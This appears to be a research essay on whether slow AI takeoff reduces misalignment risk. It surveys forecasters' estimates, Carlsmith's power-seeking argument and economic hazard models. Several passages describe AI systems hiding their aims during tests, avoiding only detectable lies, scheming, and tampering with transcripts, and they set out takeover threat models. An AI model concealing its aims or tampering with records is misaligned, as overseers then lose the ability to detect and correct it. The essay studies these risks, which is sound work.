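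The estimates also leave out gradual loss of control, which matters for slow takeoffs. Shah said it still seemed "totally possible" to him that humans might slowly hand the economy over to AI systems until they had lost control of the future, without any AI deceiving them. His 10 percent covers only AI that works against people to the point of extinction. If some cases of gradual loss of control count as misalignment, the 3 percent is too low, perhaps by a lot.

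Shah used "gradual" to mean only that there is no jump. The 3 percent figure is therefore not an estimate for a takeoff that moves in small steps but finishes in six months, which would leave people little time to find and fix problems.

Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that concerted effort could halve this loss. He reached the estimate by assuming that people will try to build AI that does what they want, then counting the ways the argument for doom could fail. There may be no real problem, a little effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would avoid disaster. Three such escapes, each with an even chance and independent of the others, would leave a risk of one in eight. They may well not be independent, though. If alignment turned out to be very hard, a little effort wouldn't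 solve it, and a developer who didn't realise how hard it was might not agree to stop.

### OpenAI's case for hurrying

Altman's essay divides the future into four cases, according to whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and says that many people at OpenAI think soon and slow is the safest. A late, slow takeoff would seem safer still, since it gives researchers just as much time during takeoff and more before it. The forum post, which reconstructs the argument charitably, agrees with this in the abstract but adds that an early takeoff is more likely to be slow.

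One reason is that coordination could become harder. When the post appeared in 2023, only a few companies, all of them Western, were at the frontier of AI, and most of them acknowledged the danger. Later there might be more of them, in more countries, with less interest in safety. The other reason is a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If chips keep improving while AI development is paused, developers who resume can use all that power at once, and progress jumps. On this view, a ban on large training runs could cause a fast takeoff.

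Hurrying also uses up time before the takeoff begins, so OpenAI's argument works only if time during takeoff is worth more. The post says it is, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, governments can respond to what they see, and the public can learn to live with AI. One commenter guessed that a six-month pause would take away about three months later. If so, the pause is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten times as much as a month now. The conclusion depends on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

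The post lists the main points of likely disagreement. Three concern whether hurrying would slow the takeoff: whether anyone can slow AI development without building up an overhang, whether the overhang will grow or shrink over time, and how likely unavoidable jumps are. Two concern the developers: how cautious today's companies are compared with future ones, and how feasible coordination is. The last is how hard alignment is. A slow takeoff could lower misalignment risk, as Shah argues, even if hurrying did nothing to bring one about. A commenter objected that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. One of the post's two writers accepted this.

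### The view in 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, OpenAI expected AI progress to be continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly change the world. In 2019 it had at first held back its language model GPT-2 out of caution. It now expects a series of ever more useful systems, of which the first AGI will be one. If progress is continuous, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so it releases models step by step.

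Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilts the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes the post as confusing about how fast OpenAI expects AGI to develop. The pace matters for the argument because people can learn much less from each system if the whole process takes ten weeks instead of ten years.

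Google DeepMind has been more explicit about this. Shah, who now leads its AGI alignment and safety work, is first author of its position paper on the subject, as AXRP's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025) notes. The paper assumes that AI abilities won't jump as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. But according to *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a web summary of the paper, it also takes seriously the possibility that progress will accelerate until there is very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. It therefore argues that AI has to speed up safety work as well. So DeepMind keeps the idea of learning from each generation but no longer counts on having years to do it.

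Speaking for himself and not DeepMind, Shah said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an episode that host Rob Wiblin says they recorded on 4 December 2025, that he still thinks catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen. His first reason is now that he has seen no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment will happen by default. He adds that people will see many of the problems in advance and do something about them. He concedes that methods that work on AI too weak to take over must also work on AI that could, and that an AI might behave well until it is able to take over. He answers that researchers can start now on the underlying problems, such as how to oversee systems that reason beyond human ability. The good behaviour of today's models doesn't reassure him much, because they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that originally worried him.

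He also describes limits on correction that he didn't mention in 2019. A model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can damage something unrelated. When problems appear in use, DeepMind therefore mostly adjusts filters outside the model instead of retraining it. This may be a sensible way to block a harmful request, but it doesn't change the model, and his 2019 argument depended on developers making more than superficial fixes.

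If AI starts to automate AI research, Shah expects it to speed up alignment research about as much as other AI research, because the work is so similar, provided companies spend the computing power on it. He is less hopeful about governments, which need different skills and may be unwilling to use AI, so he thinks help from regulators is the part of the case most likely to fail in a fast takeoff. He didn't expect a fast takeoff soon, though. He thought it might take a decade for AI to match human AI researchers, and then years, not months, for progress to explode. His test for an explosion was whether AI's scores across many benchmarks, which had risen in a straight line, began to curve upwards. The acceleration Epoch found in 2026 is the sort he said to watch for, though reasoning models may explain it.

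By September 2026 OpenAI sounded much less confident. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay OpenAI published that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he feared no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He said OpenAI would hold back from further scaling on its own if necessary, but he believed broader interventions were required. OpenAI had earlier said in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems that can improve themselves. Alongside Pachocki's essay, OpenAI published a post on how much of its research its agents now do. Fortune (2026) reports from that post that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once.

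Christiano's 10 percent estimate was among the optimistic ones in 2019, but according to 80,000 Hours, he forecast much faster gains in AI ability in 2027 and 2028 in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. He and Pachocki could both still believe that a slow takeoff would be safer, even though they have changed their minds about how likely one is.

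## The case that slow takeoff mainly raises other AI risks

Shah and Christiano think people will use the extra time in a slow takeoff to find and fix flaws in AI systems. Someone who doubts this can still expect misalignment to make up a smaller share of total AI risk when takeoff is slow. On this view, a slow takeoff gives misuse, war and concentration of power more time to cause a catastrophe, but leaves the probability of a misalignment catastrophe about the same as in a fast takeoff. Misalignment's share falls only because the other risks grow, as in the earlier hypothetical scenario.

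The view that slow takeoff lowers only misalignment's share of total AI risk combines two claims that need separate evidence: that slow takeoff increases other dangers, and that it doesn't reduce misalignment risk. Few writers defend both. Those who expect misuse or war to dominate often think misalignment is fairly unlikely anyway, and those who doubt that a slow takeoff would solve misalignment often say little about misuse.

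### Weaker systems in many hands

The online essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* mainly argues that people can do harm with AI before AI can do much harm by itself. Each year, research groups develop more powerful systems, and everyone else gets them soon after. OpenAI stopped users of its image generator DALL-E from making pornography or pictures of famous people, but these were among the first things people made with the open model Stable Diffusion when it came out. The essay concludes that unless takeoff is explosive, many people will for a time have systems just short of AGI, and some will use them for terrorism or to manipulate elections. On this view, misalignment becomes a serious problem later, once AI produces work that people can't easily check.

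Concentrating power may also require less capable AI than causing extinction through misalignment. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, Reistad argues that the technologies for stable totalitarianism, such as mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, require "strictly weaker AI."

Military dangers take time to develop for a different reason. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, ranks war as the biggest threat among catastrophes that result from human decisions. He expects AI to make cyberattacks and bioweapons more dangerous in the near term, but he puts autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research more than five years out, because armed forces are slow to develop and buy equipment. An eighteen-month takeoff would be over before most of that equipment existed. He admits that his rankings are first impressions.

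A longer takeoff also means more chances for things to go wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that people might prevent catastrophic misuse for a while but fail to do so later, once the technology, the institutions or the people involved have changed.

Some statements of this view are only about misalignment's share of total AI risk. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, asks what probably happened if the arrival of AGI goes badly. Its author guesses a "hot mess", in which many smaller troubles combine. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to keep the best models from the public, and the United States and China race in secret until the side that thinks it is briefly ahead strikes first. Because this guess assumes a bad outcome, it doesn't show whether loss of control has become less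 likely. The author does think it has, but because today's models don't seem to be scheming and there should be warning signs if that changes.

One reply is that slow takeoff also gives defenders more time. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* suggests that takeoff may be slow enough for heavy investment in defensive technology, including AI systems that guard networks and oversee other AIs. The July 2026 essay predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, but expresses less confidence about bioweapons.

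Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more worried about misuse. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, and that aligning individual systems doesn't remove that danger. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an open model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. Nielsen also doubts that humanity's usual approach to dangerous technology, which is to allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise, will work for superintelligence, because it assumes that abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. That assumption is more plausible in a slow takeoff, though, so his argument gives a reason to think slowness could lower the risk of misuse.

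Slow takeoff could also either raise or lower the risk of concentrated power. *Extreme power concentration* names two causes. The main one is that AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, so rulers no longer need their cooperation. This replacement would probably take years to spread through an economy. The other is runaway AI research that gives one group a decisive lead, which is a danger of fast takeoffs. The claim that slow takeoff raises other AI risks is therefore plausible for war and terrorism, but less clear for concentration of power.

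### If misuse comes first

The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15 percent if people develop AGI by 2070. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues that this figure only makes sense if it is conditional on humanity first surviving the deliberate misuse of weaker systems. If the chance of surviving misuse is 90 percent, for example, the unconditional risk from misalignment is 0.9 × 15, or 13.5 percent.

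In the comments, the essayist goes much further and puts the unconditional risk "well below 5%". If misuse alone explained the drop, humanity's chance of surviving it would have to be less than one in three. But the essayist also argues that work against misuse would make misaligned AI less dangerous, and that misuse might prove so hard to stop that governments restrict AI research, as they did with biological weapons, and nobody builds dangerous AGI by 2070. Either would lower misalignment risk itself, as the optimists believe and contrary to the share-only position.

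A commenter objected that misuse can prevent a later loss of control only if it is itself an existential catastrophe, and doubted that systems short of superintelligence could cause one. This seems right. Under most definitions of catastrophe, the risk of an attack that kills a million people adds to total AI risk and so lowers misalignment's share. But a few years after such an attack, AI companies would probably still be building more capable systems.

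A harder case from the same discussion is someone telling each new AI system to become superintelligent and destroy humanity. That person would presumably succeed a little before a misaligned system did the same unprompted. The reply was that the gap would be so short that preventing the first catastrophe would give little extra time to prevent the second. So the claim that misuse comes earlier is much stronger for harms that civilisation survives than for harms big enough to end AI development.

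The essay's claim that solving misuse would nearly solve alignment also has critics. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment may make misuse easier, since a system that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the two risks may be anti-correlated, because catastrophic misuse might become more likely if people learned that a takeover by misaligned AI wasn't realistic.

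If engineers in a slow takeoff learned to align AI, misalignment would become less likely and misuse perhaps more likely. Both changes would lower misalignment's share of total AI risk, so a falling share and rising misuse are what we would expect if alignment were going well. This complicates the view that slow takeoff lowers only misalignment's share.

### Systems that hide their aims

Feedback and correction depend on people seeing early failures. A system that plans ahead and has the wrong objectives might behave well during tests because passing them gets it deployed, and deployment gives it more influence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that planes and nuclear plants never try to look safer than they are. If advanced AI does, the extra years of a slow takeoff might bring no extra warnings.

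Something like this can happen without any planning. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on evolving simulated organisms. Ofria wanted to stop them from replicating too fast, so after each mutation he tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to replicate slowly some of the time, so some of the fast replicators passed the test.

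Training can also hide a flaw without fixing it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people notice, so Carlsmith expects fewer warnings as AI improves, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. People might conclude that earlier systems misbehaved only because they were less intelligent.

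Proponents of the feedback argument reply that early attempts at concealment should be clumsy. Carlsmith agrees that we would probably see crude versions first, like the lies of small children, but warns that catching a child doesn't show you can catch an adult much cleverer than you. The July 2026 essay recommends monitoring models throughout training, so that developers have a chance to catch scheming when it first appears and is still easy to spot. It also argues that today's models fail in ways related to the task they were given, for instance by following an instruction too literally, and don't secretly pursue something else. If so, one AI can check another with little danger that the two will collude.

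OpenAI agents tried to tamper with their transcripts in July 2026, and people found out, which gives the feedback argument some support. But nobody can count the attempts that people missed, so how reassuring this is depends on how good the tests for concealed behaviour are.

The main question is how long AI systems will misbehave openly before they learn to hide it. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that this period could be short or might not exist, even if AI improves gradually, because a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the risk of getting caught. If the period doesn't exist, takeoff speed makes no difference to what people can learn from open failures. If it exists at all, speed matters because it affects how long researchers have to study those failures. For example, two generations of openly misbehaving models would give researchers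 two years if each generation lasted a year, but two weeks if each lasted a week.

### Research that takes longer than the takeoff

Even a slow takeoff might also be too short to solve alignment. If the research needs eleven more years and the takeoff lasts ten, the problem remains unsolved. Hiring more researchers speeds up only the work that people can do in parallel. Every developer able to build a dangerous system then has to accept the solution and use it. Scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics, and AI developers may have commercial reasons to resist that those scientists didn't have.

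Carlsmith worries about this last step. If a safe system costs more or performs worse than a risky one, careful developers fall behind, and the most powerful systems may end up with the least cautious companies. A slow takeoff probably brings in more developers who might cut corners on safety, but it also gives governments longer to set rules for all of them. Shah's example of fairness research is consistent with both sides, since companies kept using the unfair systems while the research went on.

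We can state exactly what the argument needs. Let *R* be the number of years from the start of takeoff until the research is done and developers have adopted it. Slowness then helps only if *R* is longer than a fast takeoff and no longer than a slow one:

$$\text{gain from slowness} = P(T_{\text{fast}} < R \le T_{\text{slow}})$$

This comparison assumes that a fast takeoff lasts 18 months and a slow one lasts ten years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the 18-month figure for a lab at full speed that spends half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. It measures takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

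If *R* is certainly under a year, researchers finish in time whether takeoff is fast or slow. If it is certainly over twenty years, they finish in neither case. Both beliefs support the share-only position, though people who hold them have opposite views about how dangerous AI is. Someone who is unsure about *R* can't easily accept that position. Suppose *R* could be anything from 1 to 100 years, with each doubling equally likely. The chance of facing superhuman AI without a solution is then about 91 percent in the fast takeoff and 50 percent in the slow one.

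An unsolved problem doesn't always lead to catastrophe, and in a fast takeoff AI might do much of the research itself, which would shorten *R* too. Still, the argument that research may take too long doesn't show that a slower takeoff is useless. That conclusion requires confidence that the research will take much longer than any takeoff, and nobody has good evidence for that. Partial results may also help, because a method that catches half of all failures is worth having even if the theory behind it is incomplete.

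### Carlsmith on takeoff and power-seeking

Carlsmith's report makes the most detailed case that misalignment risk doesn't require a dramatic takeoff. He distinguishes five kinds: fast takeoffs; discontinuous takeoffs; intelligence explosions; concentrated takeoffs, which leave one group or AI system far ahead of everyone else; and recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system keeps improving itself. One kind can happen without the others, so a fast takeoff might still leave several companies level with one another. Carlsmith has found that some people assume existential risk from misaligned AI needs some combination of the five. He disagrees, and none of the six premises of his argument mentions speed. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible to build capable AI that makes plans and understands power, and that people will have strong reasons to do so. The third is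 that building such systems so that they don't seek power will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use. The last three are that some of the systems in use will seek power, that this will grow until humanity has permanently lost control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

To explain why people would use systems they can't trust, he imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more. During a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to use them, and those who refused would lose elections and market share to those who didn't. As the chimpanzees took on more work around the world, they would have more chances to take over, even if all this happened slowly.

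Many misaligned AI systems that compete with one another could take control of the future from humans, even if no single system dominates. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, although no one human rules the world.

Knowing about the danger is not enough either. Carlsmith draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote. He acknowledges many differences, and one of them favours the feedback side, because the harm from an AI that steals money or seizes a power grid is easier to see and trace than a rise in global temperature.

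In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Neither figure is conditional on takeoff speed, so we can't use them to compare a slow takeoff with a fast one.

His remarks on the comparison favour slow takeoffs. He thinks all five kinds of takeoff can make an important difference. If abilities grow faster, he says, the world has less time to learn from failures, society faces more upheaval, and a lead of a few months gives a developer or an AI system a larger advantage. When abilities grow gradually, failures can lead to product recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. As precedents, he notes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power and that governments and scientists have held back from human cloning. He thinks such corrections "could well be enough to avert catastrophe".

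Carlsmith's argument shows that misalignment can remain a serious risk in a slow takeoff. But the share-only position is true only if the risk is about as large as in a fast takeoff, which he never claims. Someone could accept all six of his premises and still think that a slow takeoff cuts misalignment risk from 20 to 10 percent.

Even among people who are very worried about AI, takeoff speed affects how worried they are. *The Problem* argues that humanity should not build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can do so safely. One commenter disagreed partly because the post "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds".

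### What the share-only position still has to show

Anyone who thinks slow takeoff lowers only misalignment's share of total AI risk has to estimate the probability of a misalignment catastrophe in both a slow and a fast takeoff, and explain why the two are close. Calculating that probability from the share also requires an estimate of total AI risk. For example, if misalignment is 30 percent of the total in a slow takeoff and its probability is still 20 percent, total AI risk must be about 67 percent.

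A slower takeoff could leave the probability of misalignment unchanged for two reasons. One is that extra time makes no difference, because alignment is easy enough to solve in any takeoff or too hard to solve in all of them, or because AI systems never show their aims early. The other is that slowness has large effects in both directions that cancel. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hazards add up over time while safety knowledge lowers them, so delay reduces risk only if the second effect is larger. If an 18-month takeoff has a misalignment hazard of 8 percent a year, the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. A six-year takeoff is equally dangerous only if its average hazard is 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, the slower takeoff halves the risk, and at 4 percent, it nearly doubles it. An exact balance would be a coincidence, so someone who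 relies on cancellation should expect slowness to change misalignment risk but be unsure in which direction.

Extra time might not change misalignment risk for several reasons, and they predict different things. If alignment is too hard for extra time to help, flaws that developers have fixed in weaker models should keep coming back in stronger ones. If it is easy enough not to need the time, the fixes should hold. But if systems hide their aims from the start, we should see few failures whether takeoff is slow or fast, just as we would if alignment were going well. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves when it may know it is being tested, such as a reliable reading of its aims from its internal workings.

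## The case that slow takeoff raises misalignment risk

A slow takeoff gives engineers more time to make AI safe, but it also gives misaligned AI more time to do harm. If engineers learn too slowly, the second effect is larger, and a misalignment catastrophe becomes more likely than in a fast takeoff. Complacency, competition and a growing number of developers could raise the risk further.

Someone can believe all of this and still think slow takeoff is safer overall. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a dangerous change early, and outsiders have more time to notice and stop a reckless project. The disagreement is about which effects are larger, and economists have recently built models that compare some of them.

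### Risk per month and risk per step

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk. For AI, state risk is the danger of having systems of a given ability in use. A misaligned system that runs for another month has another month in which it could escape its developers' control. Step risk is the danger of creating a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Developers take that risk once for each new system, however long they wait before building the next.

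A longer takeoff increases only state risk, which builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten new generations of AI, and training each one carries a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk from training is about 26 percent whether the ten generations take one year or ten. But if each generation also carries a risk for every month it stays in use, the ten-year takeoff has ten times as many months of that risk.

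Small steps don't automatically reduce step risk either. If developers cover the same ground in a hundred steps with a 0.3 percent risk each, the total is still 26 percent. Smaller steps are safer only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size. For example, if halving a step cuts its risk to a quarter, taking twice as many steps halves the total. There is some reason to expect this, because a system that differs only slightly from one that engineers know to be safe is less likely to be dangerous in a completely new way. How far the pattern holds is unclear, since what engineers learn from a system twice as capable as a human may not apply to one far beyond any human.

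### Complacency and dependence

Small steps may also get less scrutiny than large ones. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and concluded that it almost certainly couldn't. Physicists at CERN likewise checked whether their particle collider could cause a disaster. In both cases the danger would begin at one moment, so it was obvious when to check. A slow takeoff may have no such moment. Each new system looks much like the last one, which was fine, so developers could pass the point of danger without stopping to evaluate the risk.

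Every year without a disaster also makes warnings sound more alarmist. That reaction is somewhat reasonable, because safe experience with AI is some evidence that AI is safe. But that experience is weaker evidence about systems much more capable than any used so far.

During a slow takeoff, people would come to depend on AI. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand, because people make more mistakes than calculators do. If AI became that reliable at most tasks, people would stop checking its work too, and they probably wouldn't notice a system that gave subtly wrong answers on purpose. Switching AI off would also become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on it. Societies have rarely given up a technology that brought them large benefits.

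Familiarity with AI could instead make people more cautious. Most people accept that nuclear power plants need extensive safety measures, and they could come to see AI the same way, perhaps after an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The argument from complacency holds only if the failures in a slow takeoff are too small or too ambiguous to cause that kind of reaction.

### More developers

A takeoff without a sudden jump probably leaves more organisations with advanced AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, gives the reasoning. A project that makes a sudden jump in capability will probably be alone at the front, but without a jump competitors can stay close, especially if they can easily share code and improvements. High fixed costs could still limit the field to a few projects. Speed alone doesn't determine how many organisations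 have advanced AI, because even very rapid progress could lift all the projects together.

More developers mean more chances for one of them to fail. If each has an independent 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with five developers and 46 percent with twenty. These figures overstate the effect if the developers use similar methods, because they would tend to fail or succeed together. Each failure may also do less damage if power is spread widely, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued.

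One aligned system doesn't remove the danger that other developers will build a misaligned one. If its makers built it to respect human independence and scientific curiosity, it might not stop those developers. People could also make an aligned system misaligned by changing its goals later. A longer takeoff means more AI projects and more modifications to existing systems.

### How quickly people have to learn

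Suppose that misaligned AI carries a hazard of 2 percent a month. Over a 12-month takeoff, this adds up to a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. The table compares this with takeoffs four times as long, in which the hazard falls as engineers learn. The numbers are invented, and the hazard stays constant within each interval, then halves.

| Length of takeoff | Monthly hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
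|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2% throughout | 21% |
| 48 months | 2% throughout | 62% |
| 48 months | starts at 2%, halves every 12 months | 36% |
| 48 months | starts at 2%, halves every 6 months | 21% |
| 48 months | starts at 2%, halves every 3 months | 11% |

The slow takeoff is still considerably more dangerous than the fast one if engineers halve the hazard once a year, even though that makes AI sixteen times safer over four years. For the two takeoffs to be equally dangerous, engineers would have to halve the hazard every six months.

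The comparison favors the slow takeoff because it assumes that nobody learns anything during the fast one. If the hazard halves every six months in both, the risk is 16 percent for the 12-month takeoff and 21 percent for the 48-month takeoff. With the same initial hazard and rate of learning, the longer takeoff must be more dangerous, because its first year is identical to the entire fast takeoff and it then continues for three more years.

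A slow takeoff can be safer than a fast one because AI is still weak during its first year. Suppose that, before any learning, the monthly risk of catastrophe is 1 percent in the first quarter of the climb in capability, then 2, 4 and 8 percent in the other quarters. Learning halves this risk every six months. In a 12-month takeoff, AI reaches the most dangerous quarter after nine months and only one halving, and the total chance of catastrophe is 24 percent. In a 48-month takeoff, AI reaches that quarter after three years and six halvings, and the total chance is 16 percent. If learning halves the risk only once a year, the two takeoffs are about equally dangerous, at 36 percent for the 12-month takeoff and 38 percent for the 48-month one.

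So the case for slow takeoff requires that people learn from weak systems, that those lessons protect them from strong ones, and that the danger is concentrated near the end of takeoff.

### A model of a takeoff month by month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model with these features. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard per month is

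$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state risk of using AI of capability *F* for a month, and $k(F)$ is the step risk of each unit of capability gained. The company gains $\dot{F}$ in capability each month, so the second term is that month's step risk. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves both kinds of risk.

The baseline is again an 18-month takeoff, with half the computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety. The company's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research also speeds up as the AI improves, until the strongest AI does research ten times as fast as the first one with the same computing power. The company therefore needs about 15 of the 18 months to cover the first half of the capability scale, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months.

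Safety knowledge grows with time. When the company uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety research, a month of work reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns some things just by studying its own models. The other half has diminishing returns, so using all computing power for safety research would make learning only 2.74 times as fast.

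Without any safety knowledge, the total hazard over the takeoff would be

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,t'(F)\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

where $t'(F)$ is the time the company spends per unit of capability. A slower takeoff makes the first term larger and doesn't change the second. This is the case for fast takeoff in one line: if nobody learns anything, slowness only adds exposure.

### When a month of delay helps

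With learning, the benefit of another month is the knowledge gained that month multiplied by all the hazard still to come, and the downside is the state risk of running the current system for that month.

At the start of the baseline takeoff, the hazard still to come adds up to 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A month's delay removes about 0.119 of this through learning and adds only 0.002 through use of the first system, so delay lowers the risk. From month 15.9 onwards, delay raises the risk, because the current system is itself dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. A 12-month pause can therefore help or harm, depending on when it comes.

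A slow takeoff could mean extra years with AI that is only good at programming or extra years with AI that is almost superhuman, and the two are very different. If progress slows because it gets harder near the end, most of the extra time is spent with almost superhuman AI. Gan tested several rules for slowing a company down under ten assumptions about how safety research works. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers lowered the chance of catastrophe every time, by 15 to 71 percentage points. Limiting the hazard per month, which mostly slows development late, had effects ranging from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise.

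If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down usually raises the risk. In one of Gan's examples, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company do its research with AI that is 21 months out of date raises that chance by 16.8 percentage points, because the delay comes during the most dangerous months.

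One exception is that a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so afterwards the company moves through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This result depends on step risk being exactly proportional to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles step risk, catching up after the pause could be more dangerous than not pausing, which is the worry about a compute overhang.

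The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI outperforms the top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late in the takeoff reduces risk from then on, so a late delay looks better.

Extra safety work doesn't always require a slower takeoff. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the computing power for this work from customers with taking it from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the takeoff, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new system. On the same budget, the best rule tested that also slowed capability research reduced the chance by less than one percentage point more. In this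 version of the model, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from more safety effort, and extra time adds little. Slowing down matters more if people can learn much of what they need to know about safety without dedicated computing power, because that learning depends on time.

### What the numbers assume

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, as Gan acknowledges. The 8.3 percent figure comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its worked example, a takeoff at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and capping the risk that companies may take cuts this to about 40 percent. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the rate of learning to produce the 40 percent figure. Gan thus assumes that early delay helps, so the model can't be evidence for it. The model shows what else follows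 if the judgment is right, for example that late delay does harm.

Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower estimate reduces all the hazards together, so it changes how much a month of delay is worth but not the general pattern.

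Gan also ran the model with a takeoff that takes 36 months at full speed. Most of the conclusions kept their direction, but the comparison can't show whether such takeoffs are safer, because Gan set the chance of catastrophe to 75 percent in both cases. The model covers slowing down a given takeoff, and a world in which AI is harder to improve could have different hazards from the start.

Learning may not carry over as well as in the baseline. If half of what people learn from the first systems no longer applies to the last ones, and stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the first day to month 9.2. The pause still cuts the risk from 75 to 27 percent, but waiting for better systems to study leaves the months of development before the pause unprotected.

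### Competitors who won't wait

In a slow takeoff with several developers, no developer sets the pace alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models competing companies in which a catastrophe at any one wipes out all of them, but each wants to arrive first because a lead improves its chance of winning the market.

The companies in this model race even though destroying humanity would destroy them too, a risk Shah thought made racing against every competitor's interest. With three companies, each weighs only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps all the benefit of being early. As a result, a company accepts another month of delay only if the month removes 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, whereas 0.25 points would be enough if the three decided together.

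| Companies | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit on capability research | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common limit and the other two don't, the risk falls only to 57 percent. Better safety research also helps less than it should, because the companies respond by speeding up. If they learn 25 percent more from each month of research, the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent, whereas at an unchanged pace it would fall to 63. This complacency is calculated, since each improvement in safety makes going faster more attractive.

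The figures don't show that real companies will race this hard, because Gan chose the value of a head start so that three companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. If a head start had no value, the companies would take 55 months, and the risk would be 12 percent. The table also assumes that the danger for the whole industry at a given pace is the same however many companies there are. When Gan instead gave each company a fixed danger of its own, the total still rose with every company added, up to the five tested.

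In this model, competition raises the risk by making takeoff faster, so the model doesn't imply that slowness itself is dangerous. But it does undermine one version of the case for slow takeoff, because a takeoff that begins slowly may speed up if steady progress lets more companies reach the front and they race harder as their number grows.

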